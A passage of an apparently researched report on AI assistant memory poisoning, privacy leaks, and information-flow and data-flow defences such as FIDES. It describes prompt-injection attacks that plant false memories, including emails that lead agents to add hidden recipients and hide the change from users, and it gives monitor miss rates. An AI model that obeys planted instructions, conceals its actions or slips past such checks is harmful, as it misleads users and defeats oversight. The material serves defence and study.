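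Leaks can also go unnoticed for longer than a company keeps its logs. In half the affected repositories, the file containing a secret had been there for at least 217 days. If a company deletes all its logs after 30 days, it may never find out who received the data. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text early but keep a smaller record of which agent sent which type of data to whom, with pseudonyms for the people concerned. Early deletion works less well for an assistant's memory, because users want it to remember what they told it months ago.

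## Instructions and private facts kept in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants keep notes about their users for use in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that companies had begun planting advertisements in those notes. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to make an assistant remember a company favourably.

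The links sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Most major assistants accept a web address that contains a prompt, so clicking one opens a chat with the prompt already filled in. One prompt contained instructions to summarize a blog post and to remember the blog as the go-to source on cryptocurrency and finance in future conversations. The reader got the summary and had little reason to study the rest of the prompt. Free tools generate these buttons, so a website owner needs no special skill to add one.

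All the companies were real businesses, and several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites. But Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many memories changed. Success varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported attacks no longer worked on Copilot. The research is good evidence that companies want to influence assistants this way, but it is weak on how many assistants now give biased advice.

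### How a note gets into memory and back out

An assistant may save a note at the user's request or select details to save without being asked. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites an earlier study of ChatGPT in which users had asked for only 4% of the saved entries.

Some assistants keep a list of facts that the user can open in the settings, and many also draw on past conversations. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can handle a user's email and calendar, keeps its notes in text files such as MEMORY.md. Other agents use a database.

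The simplest design pastes all the notes in front of each new conversation. With a larger store, a program retrieves the entries that most resemble the current question. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this ranking ignores trust, so a convincing planted note can rank as highly as a real one. In both designs, the model may receive a note without the conversation that produced it, so a sentence from a stranger's web page can later look like the user's own preference.

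### Why a check on later actions comes too late

Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a summary button that plants a company's note in an AI assistant's memory. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant recommends that company, and the finance chief's firm signs a contract worth millions. The assistant may have only searched the web and written a report, and a permission check would have no reason to block either action.

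Sometimes the harm requires a tool call. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to read the unread email and update its memory file. One email contained a false rule about who should receive copies of messages. In a later session, the user asked the agent to email Sarah, and the agent added the attacker's address as a hidden recipient. A permission check that allowed only recipients the user had named would have stopped this. A reviewer that consulted the agent's memory to learn what the user wanted would probably have approved the email.

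Saving a note is often a tool call too, so a permission check can intervene before the note does any harm. The same test included a monitor at that step, which detected the rule about extra recipients but allowed it because the email included a plausible compliance reason.

### A false memory from one email

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on AI agents that researchers published within about ten days in July. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory attack, MemGhost. The attacker sends one email and cannot see how the agent responds. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves a false memory, reveals nothing about it to the user, and acts on it in a later session.

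Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to write such emails by testing its drafts on a simulated agent. They then tried the model on 56 new false memories with real agent software. The table shows how often all three parts of the attack succeeded.

| Agent and model | Agent checks mail on a schedule | User asks about the mail | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
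| Claude Code kit, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code kit, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

An email that simply told the agent to silently save the memory never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the training made the difference.

Asking the agent to account for its actions was an easy and surprisingly good defence, but it mostly exposed the attack without preventing it. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of those runs, and the user would have had to notice and delete it. When the agent checks mail on a schedule, nobody is present to question it. A more dependable version would have ordinary software report every change to the memory file, because that software would not follow a prompt injection's instructions to hide a change.

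Existing defences did worse. A detector that inspected each email missed 92% of the attacks. A monitor that reviewed the full record of the agent's actions missed 93% on OpenClaw and 40% on the Claude agent. The emails started in the inbox of a simulated mail server, so a real spam filter might have stopped some of them. The attacks may also work less often on newer models.

### True facts in the wrong setting

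Accurate memories can also do harm. A person may tell an assistant about an illness to get advice, then find that the assistant has mentioned it in a letter to their landlord. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem, based on Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of its setting.

The benchmark has ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts and 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms to a hospital. A model receives all the facts and writes a message to the person named in the task. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues used only the labels that all three agreed on. An average task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

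Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message includes. The violation rate covers every fact that at least one task requires the model to withhold. It is the share of those facts that the model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, over all tasks and five attempts at each. This is a strict measure, because small risks add up. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a fact in one response, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* independent responses is

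1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 5% risk per response becomes about 23% over five responses.

| Model | Facts revealed inappropriately at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, so a test with a single task would have missed most of the problem. The rate reached 25.1% only when the model made five attempts at each task. People usually send only one version of a letter, so 9.6% is closer to ordinary use.

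One message told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence, and another told a university's financial aid office about a change in blood pressure medication. More often, the model chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave the aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed and 14% of those it should not have received.

Telling GPT-5 to share only the minimum reduced violations, but its messages then left out more of the necessary information. Turning on reasoning in a Qwen model reduced violations and left its messages almost as complete. Training may help more. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that training reduced a small model's violation rate after 48 tasks from about 26% to less than 5%.

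One weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-5 both labelled the data and was tested on it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) does not use the benchmark for its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only together and much of the released data has no labels. Some labels may be missing deliberately, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left disputed cases unlabelled. The tested models are also old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current products. But for any model that sometimes overshares, small risks will add up over many tasks.

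Jarin and colleagues found the same kind of leak in a commercial assistant in mid-2026. They gave Gemini accounts facts about invented people, then prompted Gemini to send emails. Gemini disclosed the fact they were testing for in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once, including immigration status and a miscarriage. Many of their prompts may have been more probing than ordinary requests. But each leaked fact was absent from the current conversation, so it must have come from memory. A check on the recipient's address would not have caught these leaks.

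### Approving what the assistant saves

Assistants often fail to distinguish a user's request to remember something from the same words in text the user pasted. Jarin and colleagues pasted documents containing phrases such as "remember this" and then asked for help with an ordinary task. Copilot saved 65% of the facts to memory, compared with 40% in normal chats about the same facts, and Claude saved 47%, compared with 31%.

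An assistant could refuse to save anything in response to pasted text or a prompt that a link filled in. That rule would have stopped the summary buttons with little inconvenience to users, who could still type the request if they wanted to save the note. It would not stop the model from saving details without being asked.

Checking what a note says is much harder. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plain false statements to a memory store, such as that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, but accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%. The software, which Karunanidhi helped develop, screened every entry before saving it. The screen caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test but rejected none of the 360 false statements. Detecting the false playlist count would have required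 the correct count for comparison.

*MemPoison* (2026) explains that a check at this stage can examine the proposed note, its source and the existing memory, but not later notes or the task that will eventually use the notes. An attacker can therefore split a harmful rule into several notes that each look innocent.

The evidence on warning the model is mixed. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports research by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which a one-paragraph warning reduced the spread of hostile text between agents to near zero. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which planted false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models, found that defences of this kind worked inconsistently across models and against attackers who adapted to them. A warning is still worth including because it takes little effort to add,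 but an operator should not depend on it.

An assistant can also require the user's approval before it saves each note. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* recommends this after describing an attack that planted a false memory in Gemini. Gemini already displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts, but a notice only helps users who see it and act on it. Approval would let users reject a false memory before it was saved, though users of coding agents rarely refuse permission prompts. People might read memory prompts more carefully if the prompts were rare and showed the exact sentence and its source.

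### Recording where each note came from

If the system records a note's source, it can treat an email's claims differently from the user's. This works only if the record is accurate, and Microsoft's case shows how it can be wrong. A summary button puts a company's words in the user's prompt box, so simple software would record the user as the source.

The record of where a memory came from can also disappear when a model summarises several conversations into one note. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping that record in the platform's own data instead of in the summary's text. Before a risky action, a separate check uses the record to decide whether the memory may be used to justify the action. This check is better suited to catching a planted rule about email recipients than a planted opinion about a cloud supplier, because the opinion may affect only the agent's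 answer and never trigger the check.

Another option is to consider each note's source when choosing which notes to give the model. Karunanidhi's software ranked notes by a weighted sum of how similar they were to the question and how trustworthy their source was. With the default weights, trust could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 in similarity because they were worded like likely questions, so the defence had no detectable effect.

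Giving trust more weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless. In another test, where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the software retrieved no correct evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works in both situations and suggests limiting how many untrusted notes can appear in the results. That would keep some useful email and web content available without letting it crowd out everything else, but Karunanidhi has not built it.

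### Separate stores

Giving each user a separate memory store is the obvious way to protect people who share an assistant. If the bank's agent could not open Alice's notes while talking to Ben, it could not repeat them to him.

Groups also want some shared memory, so someone has to decide what belongs in it. If the agent puts a private fact there, having a separate private store does not help. *PiSAs* tested agents that served several users and had both private and shared stores, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory raised task completeness by 14 to 25 percentage points compared with having none. But the rate at which information became visible to the wrong people also rose, from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 36–50%.

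Dividing one user's stored memory by subject could keep a diagnosis out of a letter to the landlord. It would help less in the financial aid office example, where the unneeded details were on the same subject as the needed ones. Division can also separate notes that must be read together, such as one that names a person and another that only says "he".

ZoneClaw divides memory by authority instead of subject. With this design, the agent could store a claim from an email about who should receive copies without treating it as a standing instruction.

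### Expiry, review and deletion

Removing old notes should reduce leaks. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added facts that the tasks did not need, GPT-5 disclosed more inappropriate information but included no more of the necessary facts. However, an assistant cannot easily know which facts nobody will need again. Deleting notes after a set time would also limit how long a planted recommendation lasts, but the attacker may benefit for months first. Jarin and colleagues describe commercial retention periods as unclear.

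Review by the user is the most widely available control. Copilot users can view and delete saved memories or turn the feature off, and Microsoft advises people to check the list of memories and occasionally clear it. Such lists can be incomplete. After Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat history in their tests, ChatGPT's list contained 40% of the facts about an invented user, but direct questions and the list together showed that it had kept 81%. The lists in Gemini and Copilot contained none of the facts, although both assistants could recall at least a third.

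Deletion did not always work either. Jarin and colleagues deleted all saved memories and conversations, waited 48 hours and asked about each fact again. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT still gave the right answer 26.7% of the time and Copilot 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. A model could sometimes guess a fact such as relationship status, but is unlikely to guess that someone has ulcerative colitis. The exact rates are less certain because the study used only two invented people. Copilot's rate was only 1.9% when the facts had arrived in pasted text.

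A user may not spot a planted note even in a complete list of what the assistant remembers. An entry that calls a finance blog a trusted source looks like something the user might once have said. If the list also showed each entry's date and original prompt, the user could see that this one came from a summary button.

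## Labels that travel with data: Microsoft's FIDES

In several of the leaks described so far, the software that released a text had no record of its sources. Information-flow control (IFC) keeps such a record. It labels each piece of data, copies the label to everything computed from that data (taint tracking), and restricts where data with each label may go. Computer scientists have studied IFC since the 1970s. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

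FIDES's labels would have indicated that Ben was not entitled to a reply based on Alice's bank balance. But in its standard form, the system would still have shown him the reply, because it checks labels only before tool calls.

### How labels combine

FIDES labels each piece of data in two ways. The trust label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The reader label is the set of people who may read it. A text that draws on several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and its readers are the people who may read every source. If two sources have the reader sets *S*₁ and *S*₂, the text has the label

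*S*₁ ⊔ *S*₂ = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂.

The symbol ⊔ is the join, which combines two labels into the least restrictive label that respects both.

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs affect which outputs. A language model can draw on anything in its prompt, and nobody can reliably trace a sentence it writes back to its sources. FIDES therefore labels everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its input. That label may be stricter than necessary, but it is never too lenient as long as the sources have the right labels.

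Microsoft's *Information-flow control* works through an office example. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures, which only Alex and Priya may read. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet entitled to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

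{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not in that set, so the agent is not allowed to send him the text automatically. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, its readers would have been Alex, Priya and Marco. The agent's text would then have been labeled {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent it to him. The risk in this example is that the agent might give Marco too much information when answering his question, even with no attacker involved.

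### Two rules before a tool call

The first rule concerns trust. The agent may take a consequential action only if the model chose the action and its arguments using trusted data alone. The second concerns readers. The agent may send data with the reader set *S* to a group of recipients *R* only if

*R* ⊆ *S*,

meaning that every recipient may read the data.

Microsoft applies both kinds of label to an attack on coding assistants. A stranger posts a bug report in a public code repository, asking the agent to add information from a private repository as a comment. The report is labelled untrusted, and the private code carries a label that limits who may read it. Once the agent has read both, a rule can block it from posting any public comment, even if no program has recognised the attack.

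An operator can require both rules or accept either. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email if the recipients were entitled to the content or if nothing untrusted had influenced the decision. They reason that a release in a trusted context can only come from the user's own instructions, so it is presumably deliberate.

But a model can also make mistakes without an attacker. Suppose the sales figures came from a trusted internal report, and Alex asked the agent to send the team an update. The either-or rule would let the agent send Marco the figures. An operator who wants to prevent such mistakes has to apply the reader rule every time.

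### The reply that FIDES returns unchecked

At each step, FIDES can query the model, make a tool call, or finish and return a reply. It applies the rules only before tool calls, so it returns the reply with a label attached but does not check it. Costa and colleagues write that they "consider LLM queries and responses to the user as inconsequential", and they assume that attackers do not see the model's responses.

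This is reasonable for a personal assistant that reads only what Alex may read. Alex is then in every reader set, so a check on replies to Alex would never block anything.

The assumption fails when someone else reads the reply. In a group chat, the recipients are all the participants, and the reply is a leak if even one of them lacks access to one of its sources. At the bank, Alice's balance has the label {Alice} and Ben's account has the label {Ben}, so a reply based on both has the label

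{Alice} ∩ {Ben} = ∅.

No customer may read that reply, but FIDES would return it to Ben.

The assumption also fails if displaying the reply sends data elsewhere. Microsoft suggests treating links in a reply as public channels unless the operator has approved the host, but the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved host.

Costa and colleagues note that an operator can move the check to cover every action, including the final reply. The operator must then tell the program who will see the reply and decide what to show if the reply is blocked. Another system, data flow control, treats the reply as a call that it must check.

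Checking who may read the data doesn't stop false statements, because a falsehood can come from sources the reader is allowed to see. Checking trust would stop replies that an outsider could have influenced, but it would also block the summaries of outside email that people ask for, since these are all untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest that the application could instead show the user which text is untrusted. None of these measures would catch an agent's own error, such as the bad advice at Meta.

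### When the choice of action reveals the secret

Suppose Alex tells the agent to cancel Friday's team dinner if an internal report shows that sales missed their target. The agent reads the report and cancels the dinner. The cancellation contains no figures, but if Marco knows what the dinner depended on, he learns that sales missed the target. If the dinner stays in his calendar, he learns that sales met it, even though the agent did nothing after reading the report.

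The strictest standard of secrecy, noninterference, forbids this. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two possible states of the data look the same to Marco, and let *F* be everything the agent does to the data. Noninterference requires that

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *F*(*d*₁) ≈ *F*(*d*₂).

The dinner request breaks this rule because Marco's calendar starts out the same whether the sales figures are good or bad, but ends up different depending on which they are.

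FIDES enforces a weaker standard called explicit secrecy, which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), proposed as a definition of what taint tracking protects. It takes the sequence of tool calls in a single run as given. If *g* is the combined effect of those particular calls, explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

This run passes because cancelling the dinner removes it from Marco's calendar whatever the sales figures were. A run that copied the figures into the cancellation notice would fail. Explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer can infer from which calls the agent made. FIDES also ignores timing and the length of network messages, the kinds of signals that worried Lampson.

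Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains part of this gap. It proves that a monitor that watches a program run and stops it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only rules that can be judged from the steps of that run so far. Such a monitor can enforce "Marco may not open this file" but not "Marco may not learn the sales figures", because whether the cancellation reveals anything depends on what the agent would have done with other figures, which a single run doesn't show.

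Schneider adds that a monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary. One of his examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The equivalent rule for an agent would forbid any publicly visible action after it has read anything private. Costa and colleagues reject this as too restrictive, and it would make most office work impossible. In their tests, the agent could cancel a calendar event as long as the decision came from trusted data, so FIDES would have let it cancel the dinner.

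### Labels that become too broad

Once the agent has read the emails from Priya and Marco, everything it writes has the label {Alex}. If it tries to send Priya a one-line thank-you, the reader rule blocks the message because Priya may not read Marco's email. The problem would be worse in the bank's shared session, where no customer would be allowed to read any reply written after the agent had looked up both customers' accounts, even one about opening hours. Starting a new session for each customer would avoid this problem and would also have prevented the original leak.

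Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much the arrangement of a group of agents affects label creep. They simulated more than 9,000 tasks, each with up to 20 tool calls divided among several agents, and recorded the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

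Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because no intermediary picked up the label. Using more agents also reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But direct contact creates more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

No arrangement removed the problem, partly because labels in the simulation could only become stricter. Gregory and colleagues also ran it without a language model. The comparison between arrangements is therefore more useful than the exact rates. They conclude that agents also need declassification, a deliberate decision to release data that its label would otherwise block.

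More precise tracking could also help. Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which parts of the prompt influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those parts alone. The new response needs only the labels of those parts. FIDES could use this method, but the 2025 version does not.

### Hiding data from the main model

FIDES limits label creep mainly by keeping data away from the main model. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the content. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can do so without reading them, so instructions hidden in the emails cannot affect which tool it chooses.

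A model has to read the emails to summarise them. FIDES can give this job to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and store the answer in another variable. Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023. The answer's label covers only the conversation so far and the variables that the quarantined model used. If that model drafted a reply to Priya from her email alone, the reply would have the label {Alex, Priya}, so the agent could send it. An email can still corrupt its own summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to leave it empty.

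Variables would also allow a finer check on replies. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the agent's reply contains a variable name in place of a summary of hotel reviews, and the application can fill in the summary for the user. Before doing so, the application could compare the variable's reader set with the people in the chat. If anyone there lacked access, it could withhold the summary and show the rest of the reply.

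Some tasks require the main model to learn something about the hidden data. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting an email proposes, the main model has to know whether the email proposes one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options, by preventing it from generating anything else. The label records the answer's type. A policy can then let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no, which is too short to contain instructions, but not on untrusted free text.

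Short answers can add up to a long secret. A choice between *m* options carries at most log₂ *m* bits of information, so *k* such choices carry at most

*k* × log₂ *m* bits.

Fifty yes-or-no answers therefore carry up to 50 bits. Their 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, are enough to encode any 15-digit number. If the quarantined model reads a secret together with an attacker's email, the attacker can use the email to try to make each answer depend on a different bit of the secret. The attacker also needs to see what the agent does after each answer, such as whether it accepts a meeting.

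FIDES's labels do not track the total amount of information that an agent's answers reveal. Joining the labels for two yes-or-no answers gives the same label, so FIDES treats the fiftieth answer as no riskier than the first. An operator would need a separate counter to limit how many answers the agent can get about the same data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that measure how much information each output carries about its sources, which could supply the missing total. Measuring this for free text would be much harder than counting yes-or-no answers.

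### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. They combined these tasks with the benchmark's 36 attacker goals. The main tests used GPT-4o and some used o1, both of which are now old models.

Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The checks provided the security guarantee, and FIDES's variables let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on.

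| Agent | Tasks completed with GPT-4o | Tasks completed with o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with label checks | 50% | 61% |

These figures are averages over the four areas, in runs without attacks. Costa and colleagues say FIDES outperforms the basic agent with checks by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1, but these differences are in percentage points. They call the loss compared with an unprotected agent modest, but a fall from 84% to 61% seems larger than that.

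Many failures resulted from the rules working as intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule forbids when the file is untrusted. Other failures happened because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. In travel, where the rules blocked few tasks, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 41% of tasks, while the basic agent with checks completed 73%. With o1, the gap narrowed to 68% against 75%.

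The perfect security score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real operator does not have a list of the fields that attacks will use. The tests also did not include the restricted answer types, so the results do not show how well those work.

The evaluation of FIDES did not count attacks that changed only the wording of a reply. One such attack told the agent to recommend a particular place to the user. FIDES does not try to stop these attacks, because they neither change the agent's actions nor leak private data, but a user who follows the recommendation may still be harmed.

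### Asking the user less often

When a call breaks a rule, the system can ask the user to approve it instead of stopping. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted how many approvals agents would need on the AgentDojo tasks the agents completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average per run of the benchmark, while FIDES needed 18.8. With fewer requests, users may also review each one more carefully.

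Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that shows the model the labels and rules so it can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with FIDES's 36.8, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). *APPA* (2026) instead uses ordinary software to search for a permitted way to continue after a block.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an email, which makes it trusted. If the email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals, but it also covers any hidden text in the email. Prudentia has no equivalent option for releasing private data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so they prefer that Prudentia ask the user about each call.

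### The experimental releases of 2026

*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) describes FIDES, a feature Microsoft added to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES checks labels before each tool call and can hide untrusted data from the main model. It is experimental and works only in Python.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has experimental support in two products. Its command-line coding agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it after each tool result. So far, it enforces rules for some of GitHub's own tools but not for tools from other suppliers.

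The GitHub MCP server gives agents access to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can now label the results it returns. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), which documents the labelling code, a search across several repositories gets a private label if any of them is private. The code only supplies labels, so it doesn't protect an agent that ignores them.

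Agent Framework's labels are simpler than those in the 2025 paper. Instead of a set of readers, data has one of three levels: public, private, or "user identity" for the most sensitive personal data. Alice's and Ben's balances would have the same level, so a bank would need reader sets to keep one customer's data from the other. Microsoft has released a separate open-source gateway for experiments with more detailed labels of this kind.

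Someone also has to label the data. According to the May announcement, Agent Framework would treat a tool without a label as trusted and public. According to Microsoft's current documentation, such a tool's results are untrusted and public by default. Treating the results as untrusted is safer against prompt injection, but they are still treated as public, so if a developer forgets to label a customer database, the reader rule will let the agent send its contents anywhere.

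In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, Ntousakis (2026) proposes labelling whole tools instead of individual pieces of data. This takes less work, but a tool that reads both public and private repositories has to report which kind it read, or the developer has to split the tool in two.

Microsoft tells developers they can do without FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools for actions such as sending email or spending money, because the worst case is then "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". The bank's agent has no such tools, yet its answer to Ben was itself the leak. Microsoft also tells developers to treat a model's replies as untrusted and clean them before display. Cleaning can remove a dangerous link, but it would leave "£40" in the reply.

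## Treating the final reply as a checked call: data flow control

FIDES checks labels before each tool call but returns the final reply unchecked. In September 2026, researchers at Columbia University and the University at Buffalo closed that gap by making the reply part of a tool call. Their paper, *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent that can finish a task only by calling a tool named Done, whose input is the text for the user. A check that runs before every tool call therefore also covers the reply.

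A permission check on actions can stop harmful text if the developer defines the reply as an action. This is the best answer so far to the claim that such checks cannot. But in the bank example, turning the reply into a call was not enough, because nothing in "£40" identified it as Alice's balance. The new system therefore also lets a rule compare the reply with the records the agent has read.

### Rules about where data came from

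The system builds on data flow control, a way of enforcing rules inside a database. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, proposed it and left its extension to agents for later research. It relies on provenance, a record of which rows in a database contributed to each row of a result. If a query combines a supplier's row *b*₁ with a product's row *p*₂ to produce the result *o*, the provenance of *o* is

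*P*(*o*) = *b*₁ × *p*₂,

where × means that the result needed both rows.

A rule can test the contributing rows even if the result does not show them. For example, it can allow an average to be released only if at least three people's records went into it. FIDES's standard labels cannot express that rule, because an average over three customers' accounts would be labeled with the intersection of their reader sets, which is empty, so nobody could read it.

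Recording full provenance can slow a query by from 20% to a factor of 10,000. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) avoids this by rewriting each query to compute only what the rules need. This added almost no delay in tests on five database systems.

### A rule about social security numbers

To apply the method to agents, Summers and colleagues treat the agent's run as a database. The user's request has a table, and so do each tool's inputs and outputs. When the model requests a tool call, the software treats the call as a proposed new row in that tool's input table and runs the tool only if the row passes the table's rules. The input table for Done holds the reply.

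One of the paper's examples is an agent that cannot find the healthcare records of a patient called Joyce and returns Jake's instead. Another is a rule that would catch this mistake if the reply included Jake's social security number. Let *r* be the reply, *q* the patient's name in the user's request, and *p* any patient record the agent has read. The rule permits the reply only if, for every *p*,

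if *r* contains *p*.ssn, then *p*.name = *q*.

The software finds Jake's number in the reply and withholds the reply because the name on his record is not Joyce. This check does not use a language model. If the agent had found Joyce's record, the same rule would have let it give her number.

The agent then receives a retry message, "Only show requested user SSN", with the condition that failed and the tables it should use. The software prompts the model to write its next attempt as a database statement that takes its values from those tables, then checks the result again. The agent keeps its earlier work, so it can correct the reply without repeating the whole task.

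The rule relies on the name in the request because Summers and colleagues assume that users are trustworthy. A bank could not assume this. If Ben asked for Alice's balance, such a rule would compare "Alice" with "Alice" and allow the answer. The bank would have to compare each account's owner with the logged-in customer. The system supports this because a rule can also refer to tables outside the conversation, such as a list of current users.

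### Paraphrase and inference

The example rule searches for an exact string, so it would miss the same social security number written without hyphens. Short values can also cause false matches. If Ben had paid a £40 fee, a rule that blocked every mention of Alice's £40 balance would stop the agent from mentioning the fee to him. The published rules for the AgentLeak benchmark skip values of three characters or fewer, presumably to avoid such coincidences, so they would ignore "£40" altogether.

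Rewording is a bigger gap. Of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected with AgentLeak, 82% were reworded disclosures, such as a statement that an account held more than $50,000 instead of the exact figure.

A data flow rule can call a language model to look for these. In one of the paper's examples, a rule asks a model whether a file contains a secret key before the agent uploads it to GitHub. Ordinary software decides when to run the check and which text to send, so nobody can persuade the agent to skip it, but the model's answer can still be wrong.

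*data flow control data safety guarantees for agents* (2026), from DAPLab, the Columbia lab that developed the method, describes a test in which two frontier models judged whether database queries broke a US tax rule that limits deductions for business meals to 50%. Half of the ten queries in each setting broke the rule, and neither model was right more than half the time. GPT-5.5 reached 50% accuracy by rejecting every query. The test was small, and checking deductions across many records may be harder for a model than recognising a reworded diagnosis. AgentLeak's model judge was far more accurate.

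Some leaks come from combining answers that are each harmless. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may release only totals. It gets a department's total travel expenses, *T*, and then the total without one employee, *T*′. Each query follows the rule, but *T* − *T*′ is that employee's expenses. To prevent this, a check would have to evaluate both answers together.

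An agent can even work out a value it never received. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests a gate that removes forbidden records and fields from tool results. Four final answers still contained an exact value that had never entered the agent's context. A rule that compares the reply only with what the agent has read would miss these values. Data flow rules can also compare the reply with the source database, which would catch an exact match but not a vaguer conclusion drawn from the same data.

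### What happens inside the model

The software records what the model received and what it wrote, but not how the first led to the second. FIDES treats everything in the prompt as having affected the output, which leads to label creep. The social security rule in effect treats a record as unused unless its text appears in the reply. Under a rule like that, the bank's agent could still tell Ben the opening hours after looking up both accounts, but it could also tell him that Alice is short of money.

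The database statement in a retry gives better evidence of where some values came from. If the agent is reordering a shirt and its statement takes the product number from the order history, the software can verify that source. But no query can fetch a prose summary from a table, so the model has to write it and the software must compare texts again.

Data that passes through several steps is also hard to track. An agent might summarise Alice's account in a file and use that file in a later reply. Summers and colleagues leave such flows to future work.

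### Results on four benchmarks

Summers and colleagues tested the system with five open-weight models. Averaged over the models, the share of successful attacks or leaks ranged from 30% to 74% across the four benchmarks without a defence, and from 0.2% to 14% with the system. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Successful attacks or leaks | Tasks completed |
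|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, office tasks | 560 | −23.7 | +12.7 |
| AgentDyn | 560 | −40.9 | +6.5 |
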